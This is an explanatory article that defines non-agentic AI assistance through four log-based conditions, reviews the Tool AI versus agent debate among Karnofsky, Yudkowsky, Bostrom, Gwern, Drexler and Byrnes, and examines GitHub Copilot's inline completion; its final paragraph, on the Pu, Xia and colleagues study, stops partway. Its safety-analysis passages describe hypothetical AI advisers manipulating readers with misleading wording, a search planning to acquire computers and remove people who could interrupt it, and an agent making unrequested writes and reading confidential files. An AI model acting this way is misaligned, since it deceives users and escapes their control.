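# Non-agentic AI assistance: tools that run only when a person asks

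## What makes an AI assistant non-agentic

Non-agentic AI assistance is AI that works only when a person asks for it. The person types a question or presses a button, and the program does a limited amount of work, shows the result, and stops until the next request. It changes files, settings and stored memories only if the person wants it to. A translation box on a web page can work this way, as can a button that summarises the document on the screen.

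The opposite of a non-agentic assistant is an AI agent, roughly a program that carries out a task through many steps without a person directing each one. The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed how researchers define and measure agents and found no standard definition. Big developers also differ. OpenAI calls a system an agent if it accomplishes tasks independently for someone, while Anthropic's definition depends on whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) reviewed eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks and found no widely used, binding legal definition of agentic AI.

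Readers therefore learn very little from the label "not an agent" alone. It is more useful to describe what the restricted product does and does not do, using four properties: human invocation (a person deliberately requests each piece of work), no autonomous loop, no background inference and no implicit state change. The last three use terms that need defining.

### Calls, scaffolds and loops

A language model turns input text into output text. A model call is one request to the model and the output it returns. The model does nothing between calls. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022), a paper on machine consciousness, describes an ordinary call as one that takes a limited amount of input, keeps no internal state afterward, and ends once the output is complete. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier question only because ordinary software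 adds the earlier conversation to the new input.

That ordinary software is called the scaffold, or harness, and it controls when the model is called and what happens to its output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as a large language model (LLM) plus a harness, which builds the prompts, processes the answers, runs outside tools and keeps track of state. Most of the choices that make a product agentic or not are in the harness's code, which a programmer can read.

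A tool call is an operation outside the model, such as a search or a file edit, that the model's output triggers. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works*, the model outputs a structured request, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

After receiving that result, the scaffold can call the model again, and the new output may contain another tool request. An autonomous loop is a cycle in which the model's output determines whether and how the system takes another step, without a person acting in between. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, the loop ends when the model produces an output with no tool request. No one sets the number of steps in advance. Answering a question about which files are in a folder might take two or three passes, while reworking a program's login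 code and updating the tests can take dozens of tool calls.

### A definition in terms of a log

The four properties can be stated as conditions on a log. Suppose a product records one time-stamped line for every human act, model call and write. A write is a change to something that lasts, whether a file, a setting, a stored memory or an outside system. A request is a human act that asks for a particular piece of AI work, and it stays open until the result arrives.

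1. Human invocation: every model call traces back to a request that asked for that work.
2. No autonomous loop: the scaffold fixes a ceiling on the number of model calls before the run starts, and no output decides whether a further step follows.
3. No background inference: no model call falls between requests.
4. No implicit state change: every write is one that the person requested or confirmed.

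The loop condition has two halves because a ceiling on the number of model calls is too weak on its own. An agent limited to 50 calls per run always stays within its ceiling, but the model's outputs still determine how many calls it makes, from 1 to 50. A scaffold that always makes three calls, one to draft a letter, one to check it and one to shorten it, passes the condition because each output feeds the next call but none can add a fourth. The smallest program in Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent*, with one user message, one tool call and one result, is harder to classify. The model's output triggers a step that would not otherwise have happened, and the result goes back to the model. On a strict reading, this program fails the condition, though engineers disagree about which short or fixed cycles count as loops.

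This list is a working definition, and no standard sets it. The condition on writes resembles Tool AI, Holden Karnofsky's 2012 term for AI that computes and displays options but does not carry them out. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* recommends separate episodes of operation, very little memory and a hard limit on reasoning cycles. These recommendations overlap closely but not completely with the four properties, and they serve a different purpose, which is to keep software from the kind of continuity that the paper links to consciousness. Official work has so far focused on defining agents. OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* collects the features that existing definitions of agents mention most often, which helps to describe agents but leaves open what a product must lack to be non-agentic.

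Human invocation and the ban on background inference are different conditions, though they can look the same. The first concerns where a model call came from, and the second concerns when it happened. Background inference means model calls made when no person has requested their result. In the log, these calls appear between requests.

A saved search pulls the two apart. Noessel, in *Fait Accompli*, an excerpt from a book on software design, counts an ordinary web search as a tool, much like a hammer, because the result follows at once from what the user did. If the user saves the search, so that it keeps running and reports new results, it becomes what Noessel calls a "persistent, background assistant". Now put a language model behind it. Every run traces back to the moment when somebody pressed Save, so there is an invocation, but the run at three in the morning happens with no request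 open. (One can object that a standing order is not a request for a *particular* piece of work. In that case the saved search breaks both conditions, and the verdict on the product stays the same.)

Conversely, a model call can run during a user's request without the user having invoked it. Suppose a person asks for a translation, and while that request is open, the scaffold makes a second model call that rates the person's mood for the marketing department. No call runs between requests, but the second call still has no invocation because the person asked only for a translation.

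### One contract, two logs

An invented example illustrates all four conditions. A person attaches a 40-page supply contract and types "summarise this contract", once in a single-call tool and once in an agent whose scaffold allows up to 50 model calls per request.

| Time | Single-call tool | Agent | Condition the agent breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00:00 | Human act: attaches contract, asks for summary | Human act: the same | None |
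| 09:00:02 | Model call 1: contract in, 400-word summary out. Program stops. | Model call 1: contract in; output requests a search of the shared drive for the master agreement that clause 3 mentions | No autonomous loop |
| 09:00:15 | | Model call 2: search results in; output requests the master agreement | No autonomous loop |
| 09:00:20 to 09:00:50 | | Model calls 3 to 5: master agreement and two older contracts in, one per call; each output requests the next file | No autonomous loop |
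| 09:01:00 | | Model call 6: a third older contract in; output requests three writes | No autonomous loop |
| 09:01:05 | | Write 1: summary saved in the shared folder. Write 2: memory note that this person handles supply contracts. Write 3: a new daily check of the master agreement | No implicit state change (three times) |
| 09:01:10 | | Model call 7: 400-word summary out, no tool request, loop ends | None |
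| Tue 06:00:00 | | Model call 8: master agreement in, "no change" out | Human invocation; no background inference |
| Total | 1 human act, 1 model call, 0 writes | 1 human act, 8 model calls, 3 writes | All four |

The agent made only seven of its permitted 50 calls on Monday, but it still broke the loop condition because six of the seven outputs led to a further step. Small changes in what the person did would have prevented other breaches. Write 1 would have been fine if the request had been "summarise this contract and save it in the shared folder". The memory note would have been fine if the person had first clicked yes in a confirmation box. If the person had asked for the daily check, that request would have counted as the invocation for Tuesday's call, but the call would still have been background inference.

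Opening the three older contracts does not by itself violate the conditions, which cover writes but not reads. This is a gap in the definition, because reading confidential files can do harm, most obviously when their contents go to another company's servers.

The agent may also have produced the better summary, because clause 3 depends on the master agreement and the single-call tool received only the contract. A person using that tool has to notice the reference, find the master agreement and ask again with both documents attached. The main drawback of the restriction is that the person has to do this work.

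### A product that waits and a model without goals

People use "non-agentic" to describe both what a product does and why its model produces one output rather than another. System-level non-agency means that the deployed product has the four properties, whatever the model inside is like. Model-level non-agency means that the model does not select its outputs to bring about outcomes. A log of events records what the product did, but not why the model produced a particular output.

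Agency in the model and agency in the system can each exist without the other. If the model in the single-call contract tool had been rewarded in training whenever readers went on to sign, it could well end up playing down the clauses that put people off. The log would show one request, one call and no writes, so the product would be non-agentic at the system level even if its summaries steered readers towards signing. A spam filter, which Noessel gives as an example of an agent that works quietly in the background, is the opposite case. Its model may only estimate the probability that a message is junk, but the scaffold calls the model for every incoming message without anyone asking, and moves the high scorers out of the inbox.

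Osmond and Jego attribute agency almost entirely to the system. They say a huge state-of-the-art model that only generates text in a single pass has "zero agency", whereas a smaller, older model is highly agentic once it runs in a loop with write access to a database. This is sensible advice for regulators, because an inspector can find loops and permissions in code. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a conference on open AI and safety, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) similarly describe a growing recognition that safety belongs to the system at least as much as to the model. But "zero agency" is too strong for the model-level sense, because training can favour even a single answer for its effect on the reader, whose actions then carry that effect into the world.

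The two senses of non-agency also need different evidence. Logs and scaffold code can establish system-level non-agency, while model-level non-agency depends on how training selected the model. One proposed safeguard is consequence-invariance, which means that the effects of deployed outputs never influence which model training selects.

### Where the restriction falls on autonomy scales

Most published work grades systems on a scale rather than dividing them into agents and non-agents. This practice comes from the study of human operators and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea remote control, with the levels of driving automation as a later descendant. Lassiter and Bent compare four recent scales for AI, which can use the same term differently. Morris and colleagues call an AI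 a "consultant" when it plays a substantive part but only after a human invokes it, while on another of the four scales the consultant is the human.

That other scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. To show how the levels differ, the essay varies only that role and keeps the model, the tools and the request the same. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

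- Operator: the user plans the research and calls on the agent for pieces of it, such as a summary of a report.
- Collaborator: user and agent share a plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- Consultant: the agent plans and does most of the work and asks the user for preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over.
- Approver: the user steps in only for obstacles and consequential actions, for example to supply a password.
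- Observer: the agent delivers a finished report. The user has an activity log and an emergency off switch.

Non-agentic assistance belongs at the operator level, the lowest on the scale, where the agent needs invocation or approval before it acts. But this level also includes products that lack some of the four properties. In the essay's example, an operator-level agent follows what the user is doing and suggests search queries, unrequested, when the user opens a search engine. If a model call produces those suggestions, the product lacks two of the four properties, human invocation and no background inference. The operator level also doesn't limit how many model calls may follow a single click.

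Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade systems by how much of the program's course the model controls. They illustrate each level with a scrap of code:

| Level | Code | What the model controls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Nothing in the program's flow |
| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | Which of two paths the program takes |
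| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | Which function runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Whether the program goes on, and what it does next |
| Fully autonomous agent | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | New code, which then runs |

The autonomous loop first appears at the level whose code uses `while`. A router can break the same condition at a lower level, if one of its paths contains another model call and the other does not. This scale does not consider who started the program. A simple processor stays at the lowest level even if a timer runs it every night, although each of those runs is background inference. The two scales therefore cover different parts of the restriction, one the user's role and the other the program's flow.

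Both treat agency as a matter of degree, for different reasons. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. That involvement can range from direct control to light supervision, and a developer can choose any level for the same model with the same tools. The essay distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while a well-equipped agent that keeps checking with its user has the reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) puts autonomy and agency on separate axes with five levels each and notes that low autonomy is often a deliberate choice in high-stakes work.

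Mitchell and colleagues distinguish AI systems by how much control people have handed over to them. They argue that the risk to people rises with each increase in the system's control. They oppose full autonomy but accept systems that keep some human control, a position that depends on treating autonomy as a matter of degree. They think writing that ignores these differences of degree has added to public confusion about what agents are.

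Osmond and Jego reject the idea of levels of autonomy and criticise the EU's AI Act for referring to "varying levels of autonomy". They argue that moving from a single pass through a model to a continuous loop is a change of structure, not degree. Their argument is strong for one run of one program, where either an output determined a further step or none did. Products are harder to classify because their functions can differ in autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and placed them on the five-role scale, and many covered a range. Within a single product, regular chat can be at the operator level while a "deep research" function ranges from consultant to observer. Six of the 30 were business platforms on which a new email or a database change could start a run without any human action.

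Because of this mixture, the log treats each run separately. Each run either meets or fails each condition, and a product is non-agentic only if every run meets all of them. A single deep-research button therefore disqualifies a chatbot, even if all its other runs meet the conditions.

To measure an agent's level on the scale, Feng and colleagues propose to test it on benchmark tasks with no help from a user, then add help in rounds, starting with simple approvals, until it reaches some threshold of success. The help it needed sets its level. Taken literally, this test would place a single-call summariser that succeeds at the first attempt at the observer level, the top of the scale, although it never does anything unasked. Staufer and colleagues used a cruder test of a product's behaviour, admitting it to their index only if it could reliably make at least three autonomous tool calls. An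 assistant that can chain only two calls on its own would therefore be excluded from the index, but it would still be too agentic to meet the four properties.

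## The 2012 Tool AI proposal and the case against it

Before companies sold AI agents to the public, people who worried about advanced AI argued over whether it should act or only advise. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, by Holden Karnofsky (2012), made the best-known case for only advising. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and the post explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. That charity worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a machine vastly more intelligent than people. It expected an AGI to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores states of the world, and hoped to find one that matched human values. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred outstanding experts had checked the design. He thought a machine that never carried out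 its own plans would be much safer.

### Two programs with the same first step

The proposal compares two programs, an agent and a tool. Both calculate, from a fixed set of data D, which action A would score highest on some measure P. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays A along with its likely effects and other actions that would score well. Karnofsky argued that almost all existing software keeps the calculation separate from the execution, so programmers can leave out the execution and write a good display in its place.

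His main example was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. The program isn't designed to get drivers to choose a particular route, so deceiving them would serve no purpose. IBM's quiz program Watson could work as either an agent or a tool. It spoke its answers aloud on *Jeopardy!*, but it could also have listed its top candidates with a score beside each.

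Other writers had discussed "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, but they usually pictured them as confined agents with their own goals. Karnofsky said a tool contains no agent to confine, because describing such a program as wanting anything is a category error.

The proposal claims that the product executes nothing, which is close to the condition on writes, and that the program inside it has no goals, which is model-level non-agency. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and the most serious objections rely on this point. The proposal also leaves out human invocation and background inference, so a program that recalculated routes all night and displayed them in the morning would still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

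Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. One was that a self-improving AI must become an agent. He replied that the improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. He said a tool that needed more data could explain what to collect and why, or take a few simple actions that its programmers had judged safe, such as searching Google. He also argued that people who built agents in a race for power would ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theory too, so the remedy was security against them.

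In his answer about data, Karnofsky expected people to stop reviewing particular data requests once those requests had proved reliable. He concedes a lot here, because once nobody reviews a query that depends on the previous query's result, the program has an autonomous loop. A tool could become an agent this way through a series of decisions that each look sensible.

### Harm before anyone acts

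Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered for the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky started from a sketch that Karnofsky had written during a 2011 discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. (GiveWell (2011) published a transcript of their conversation.) In simplified form, the sketch runs:

```
for each possible action:
    predict the outcome
    score the outcome by what the user wants
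report the action with the best score
```

No real planner can work through every possible action. Even map software uses shortcuts to find a good route without examining every one. For harder problems, finding the shortcut is most of the work. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that solved such problems better than people would have to do original research and write its own code. It would be much stranger than a route finder, and its answers would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted.

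People would also struggle to check those answers. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation rests on a search tree of billions of move sequences. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by inspection that the protein will fold as predicted.

Requiring plans that people can understand is an obvious remedy, but the program must then choose its explanations by predicting how readers will interpret them, and it could do harm with words alone. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide. This eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true, although the program did nothing except answer. Yudkowsky offered this to illustrate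 how a goal can go wrong, without claiming that this particular failure would occur.

In the comments below the reply, Karnofsky proposed a more exact design. One part of the program computes a plan, a fixed routine prints it, and another fixed routine answers questions about the plan's effects. People study the output, adjust the program until the plans look safe, and carry them out by other means. He used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, as the planner.

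Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own sensory input, in internal terms that nobody can read, so the printing routine would have nothing meaningful to print. A more readable planner would still have to select which effects are important enough to report. For example, if a plan frees storage space by overwriting everyone's music, a program that lacks the information that people value music might leave that out.

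Karnofsky replied that map software also represents the world in an alien way, but its programmers built an interface that drivers understand. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good interfaces for explaining its recommendations. Neither had looked into it, and the exchange ended there.

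The disease example depends on designing the program to score an answer by what happens after someone reads it. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes this from scoring a plan by what would happen if the client followed it. In an invented example, treatment A is worth 10 units of health to a patient and treatment B is worth 6. When the program describes them honestly, 40 per cent of patients accept A and 90 per cent accept B.

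| What the program displays | Benefit if followed | Share who accept | Score by effect on readers | Score if followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, described honestly | 10 | 40% | 4.0 | 10 |
| B, described honestly | 6 | 90% | 5.4 | 6 |
| A, described misleadingly | 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 10 |

A program that uses the first score chooses the misleading description, while one that uses the second chooses treatment A. The wording does not affect the second score, so misleading someone cannot raise it. The prophecy of death also loses its advantage, since it works only through the patient's reaction.

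This answers the example well, but the same difficulty now arises in whatever writes the description. If that part learns from readers' reactions, the system is using the first score again. Drexler accepts that competition may favour systems with perversely appealing messages. So Yudkowsky was right that removing the execution step does not make advice safe, though his example does not show that every powerful adviser would manipulate people.

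### When a search finds the wrong thing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tool AI in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagined a programmer who writes a formal test of success and lets the software search for anything that passes. The stronger the search, the more likely it is to find solutions the programmer never had in mind, and some of them will be terrible.

*Tools versus agents*, a post from the same debate, describes a long list of options that such a tool might display. Many are ways to kill or lobotomise all humans, and the good options may be missing. The post argues that the list is still useful because people can see from it that the tool has misinterpreted their request. They can then correct the tool and ask again, whereas an agent would already have started on the first option.

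That reply works for plans that look monstrous. But a summary can leave out a plan's main drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light, a problem Gwern credits to Stuart Armstrong in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. People also check less as they come to trust a tool. Displaying the plan therefore protects them best against the mistakes they were already most likely to notice.

In a passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom also worried that a sophisticated search might plan its own work, such as where to look first and how to use the available computers. Its plan could then come to include acquiring more computers and removing the people who could interrupt it. Bostrom concluded that a tool may only seem safe, and that if agent-like behaviour is going to arise anyway, programmers would do better to build an agent openly, so they can see which criteria determine its output.

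For this to happen, the search needs a way to act while it is running. A scaffold that fixes the number of model calls and allows no tool calls blocks the ordinary ways of doing this, though it can't rule out security flaws or a persuasive answer. Bostrom's conclusion is much stronger for a system that is called a tool but can already run code or reach the internet.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, recalled assuming that AI experts had good reasons not to worry about advanced AI, and thinking that the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for one of them. Partly because of the reception of Bostrom's book, he came to believe that no established field had the relevant expertise. He did not say that anyone had refuted the case for tool AI.

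### Do agents win anyway?

Gwern argued in a 2016 essay that even if someone built a safe tool, people would abandon it because agents are worth more money and are more intelligent.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a process's total time goes on steps that a machine can accelerate, then even infinitely fast machines can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). For example, if a person's approval accounts for half the delay in a trading system, faster software can never more than double the system's speed. As the software improves, the person becomes the bottleneck, and a rival who removes the person outcompetes a firm that still waits for approval.

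People can become a source of error as well as delay. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern adds that most customers never wanted advice. A driver, for example, wants to arrive, and directions are only a substitute for a car that drives itself. Law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but the pressure towards it remains.

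Yudkowsky had already noted that most software acts without waiting for a person's approval. For example, a computer reallocates its memory automatically, and a car's stability control activates automatically when the car skids.

Amdahl's law also implies that the pressure to remove the person is weak when their part takes little of the total time. If a person spends ten minutes approving a plan that then takes a week of computing, removing them saves only ten minutes. Drexler similarly argues that competition gives little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He also distinguishes taking part in AI research from guiding or monitoring it, which he says can stay outside the fast inner cycle of the research. This is a plausible defence of human control, but it doesn't preserve the four properties, because a system that runs for a week has an autonomous loop even if a person supervises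 it closely.

Gwern's claim about intelligence is more original. He begins with a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can always choose to only answer, and can do better wherever another action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

The practical advantage comes from choosing what to learn from. If a drug becomes toxic above an unknown cutoff among 1,000 possible doses, a program that receives test results for random doses needs roughly 1,000 of them to locate the cutoff exactly. A program that picks each dose itself can test the middle one, rule out half the range and repeat, which takes about ten tests. In general, for an error of ε, the number of examples needed falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Gwern extends the idea to choosing which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, and even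 how to design the next model. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

Many of these choices happen during training or within a single model call, where they don't break any of the four properties. AlphaGo chose its own games while it was learning, but the finished program can serve as a tool that receives a position and displays a move. Drexler makes the same distinction between learning and competence, which he considers separable in practice. The restriction forbids only the choices a model makes during a user's request, such as opening another document or testing an answer and trying again. These choices can matter a great deal, as with the supply contract whose third clause referred to a missing agreement. Researchers have measured the gain from such loops in bug fixing.

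Moving the agency into training can make the model itself more agentic. YouTube's recommendation system, for example, used to predict the next video a person would watch. YouTube replaced it with one that used reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model on rewards for its choices. The product still only displayed a list of videos, but in a 2019 talk that Gwern cites, a researcher on the project said the new system could lead users "toward a different state". The researcher also called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

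Gwern makes a similar argument about Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example. Gwern guesses that Google tests versions of the product on its users and keeps the ones that increase usage. Drivers' movements also feed back into its data. Gwern therefore calls it a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. Even if the guess about Google's testing is wrong in its details, the argument applies to any product whose maker selects versions by their effect on users.

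### Bootstrapping, agreements and bounded services

Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) answered the economic argument. Byrnes assumed that someone had already built an oracle that gives honest, non-manipulative answers. If that oracle proved too weak, people could ask it how to build a stronger one, make the changes themselves and repeat the process. They could also ask it how to design a safe agent. This bootstrapping would close some of the gap in ability without letting the system modify itself.

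On competition, Byrnes argued that every safe design has a more powerful and less safe rival, so a cautious agent loses to a reckless one just as a tool loses to an agent. Society will therefore need to agree to hold back at some point, and Byrnes thought tools were a good place to stop because the rule is simple. An outside auditor has at least a chance of verifying that an AGI only puts pixels on a screen, whereas nobody could write an equally clear rule about how much impact an agent may have. Byrnes also expected that turning an oracle into a dangerous agent would be harder than removing the safeguards from an existing agent.

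That last reason now looks weak, because turning a language model that answers questions into a basic agent takes little code. Byrnes had said it was hard to judge how large this barrier was, and in 2022 he added a note that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The case for a simple rule has held up better. The pixel rule is stricter than the condition on writes, because it forbids changes that the user asks for. One commenter doubted that companies would ever accept such a rule. A company that had profited from each upgrade would insist that the next one was still harmless, especially if a competitor was about to make it.

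Drexler proposes a different way to get powerful AI without a single powerful agent. He describes a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. His standard example is translation, since a translation system can contain an enormous amount of knowledge about the world and still only translate. Some services would develop new services, so AI could keep improving without any one system rewriting itself.

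Drexler (2023) applied this to language models in *Role Architectures*. Some model calls propose plans and others criticise or evaluate them. A person chooses among the plans, and the work proceeds in small steps that people can review and revise. Each task is a separate episode with no memory of the last. Drexler argues that language models have disproved the idea that intelligence requires goals, because a model trained purely to predict text has no preference for one state of the world over another. Yoshua Bengio's later proposal for a "Scientist AI" builds on a similar hope.

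The same essay lists ways this can fail. Language models can imitate power-seeking agents because their training text is full of such characters. Further training on human feedback may give them preferences of their own, and long-term memory breaks the separation between episodes. Limits on a service still allow an autonomous loop, as does a cap on model calls.

### A planner and someone who obeys it

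All of these defences keep a person between the plan and the action, but that person may contribute very little. An agent needs a goal, some knowledge of its situation, and the ability to plan and act, and these don't all have to be in one place. A company, for example, can sign contracts and hire people as a legal entity, but it can't think, so its board of directors plans for it.

An oracle could take the board's place. Each morning an employee asks it what the company should do, carries out the plan it gives, and types in the results the next day. In the oracle's log, every model call has an invocation, the oracle makes no writes to any system, and a human act separates each call from the next. But if the employee never refuses a plan, the oracle's output determines every step the company takes. The oracle and the company then make up an agent together, even though the oracle on its own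 has all four properties.

Whether a person and a tool together form an agent in any worrying sense depends on what the person contributes. A person who sets the goal, understands the plan and sometimes rejects it is using a tool, while one who carries out whatever appears on the screen contributes only the physical work. The rejection rate is a poor measure of this, because a person may approve every plan simply because the plans are good. A better test would slip in some plans with known defects and count how many the person stops. Yudkowsky thought safety specialists needed to work out exactly what is gained by having plans pass through a human, and admitted he had made little progress on it.

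The four properties describe the product and not its user, so they can't be used to answer this question. They do guarantee the user a chance to refuse, which an unattended agent removes. That is a real difference even if many people would not use the chance.

### The assistants of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, consumer assistants that act without a prompt included Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini Spark and OpenAI's Dots. GitHub Copilot had already grown from code completion into an agent. The three consumer assistants fail to meet at least one condition for a non-agentic tool, that it runs only when a person asks. Karnofsky had expected advanced AI to wait for its user, as ordinary software does. Gwern's forecast looks better on this point, because three competing companies all chose to build assistants that don't wait.

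Their choice shows that the companies expect to gain from assistants that start work by themselves. It is weaker evidence about what users want, because a company may profit from an assistant that brings people back more often, whether or not they would have asked for its help. Chatbots that answer when someone types a question are also still available, so agents have not yet replaced tools. A fairer test of demand would be to ship the same assistant with unprompted action switched off, then count how many people turn it on and leave it on.

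Gwern's economic claim is about what people will choose, so even overwhelming demand wouldn't settle Yudkowsky's claim about what could hurt them. A good record for consumer assistants would be weak evidence about a planner whose proposals no human can check. A bad record would count against letting a model act unprompted, but it wouldn't prove that the same model is safe when it only answers questions, since its answers could still manipulate the reader.

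Byrnes's agreement to stop at tools would have been easier to reach before agentic products had customers. A company that now limits its products to the four properties has to give up features its competitors already sell.

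## GitHub Copilot: what counts as invoking a tool

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and review code, released a technical preview of Copilot in June 2021. Copilot ran inside the programmer's editor and suggested code as they typed. It resembled a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it displayed text and changed nothing until the programmer accepted it. But it displayed the text without being asked, so whether such a product runs only when a person invokes it depends on what counts as invoking it.

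### From a pause in typing to grey text

Suppose a programmer types the first line of a function and stops to think:

```
def average(numbers):
```

Inline completion, Copilot's original function, then works roughly like this:

1. The Copilot extension in the editor restarts a short timer at every keystroke. When the typing stops for a fraction of a second, the timer runs out.
2. The extension collects the code around the cursor, often with pieces of other open files, and sends it to a language model on a server.
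3. The model returns a likely continuation, here `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)`.
4. The extension checks that the continuation still fits, and discards it if the programmer has typed something different in the meantime.
5. If it fits, it appears in grey after the cursor. The Tab key inserts it, and Escape or further typing removes it.

Other completion tools use different triggers. Code4Me, the research plugin in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024), calls its model after certain characters, such as a full stop or an opening bracket, or when the user requests a completion manually. The paper proposes a filter, trained on past use, that predicts whether the user will welcome a suggestion. That prediction determines whether the main model runs.

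Programmers never see the results of much of this computation. JetBrains' editors show only a third of the completions that still fit the code when they are ready, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026). Copilot users accept about 30 per cent of the suggestions they see, according to earlier research cited in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). If both figures held for one product, programmers would accept about one in ten of the completions that still fit the code.

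### Asking for the work and accepting the result

A log of the example would contain some keystrokes, a model call, a press of the Tab key and a write. The write is fine because the programmer confirmed it, and the loop condition holds because one pause leads to one call. But the call breaks the other two conditions. The programmer was writing code, not requesting any, so the call has no invocation and no request was open when it ran.

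Researchers disagree about whether inline completion is proactive. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, call it the best-known form of proactive assistance, and note that Copilot's chat still needs human input. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) calls existing coding assistants "fundamentally reactive" because they help only after an explicit query. That is true of a simple chat window, but true of inline completion only if every keystroke counts as a query.

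Requiring the programmer to accept a suggestion protects their file, but other effects occur before they decide. By the time the grey text appears, the code has gone to a server and the computation has cost money. The programmer has also seen the suggestion, which may influence what they write even if they reject it. Accepting a suggestion also doesn't mean the programmer has checked it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites research in which developers often accepted a snippet and put off validating it.

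Invocation alone is not enough. The agent that summarised the supply contract began with a request, then made three writes nobody had asked for. The constraint should therefore require an invocation for every model call and the user's acceptance of any lasting change the request did not specify. Someone who clicks "rename this variable throughout the file" has specified the change, so a second confirmation would add little.

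If inline completion runs only when a person asks, each suggestion takes one extra key press, for which editors already offer a shortcut. The more serious drawback is that people miss suggestions they would not have thought to request.

### Experiments on help that nobody requested

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of unrequested help. They gave 65 students Python tasks, with 20 minutes for each of two assistants. One was an ordinary chat window, and the other was one of three versions of the same chat that also made suggestions unasked. All versions used GPT-4o.

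| Version | When suggestions appeared | Rise in test cases passed, compared with chat | Share who preferred it to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | After 5 idle seconds, at most every 20 seconds | 18% | 90% |
| Suggest and Preview | The same, with a button to preview the edit in the code | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent Suggest | As often as every 5 seconds, with five suggestions instead of three | 11.6% | 47% |

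People solved more of their tasks with every version, but fewer than half preferred the most insistent one. Participants called it distracting and annoying.

The comparison has a serious flaw as evidence about invocation. The proactive versions could read the participant's code but the ordinary chat could not, which is why one participant called the chat "pretty useless". Some or all of the gain may have come from access to the code. The study did not test an assistant that can read the code but waits for someone to press a button. The proactive versions already had such a button, and participants used it between 1.7 and 2.9 times on average in the two calmer versions. Testing an assistant with only the button would show how much the unrequested suggestions add.

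In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Xia and colleagues had 18 programmers use three versions of one assistant, each for a different small Python project. PromptOnly answered typed messages and comments in the code. CodeGhost also started conversations and edited code on its own, for example after the programmer finished a block or ran the program. The full version, Codellaborator, added a visible cursor for the AI and separate discussion threads beside the code.

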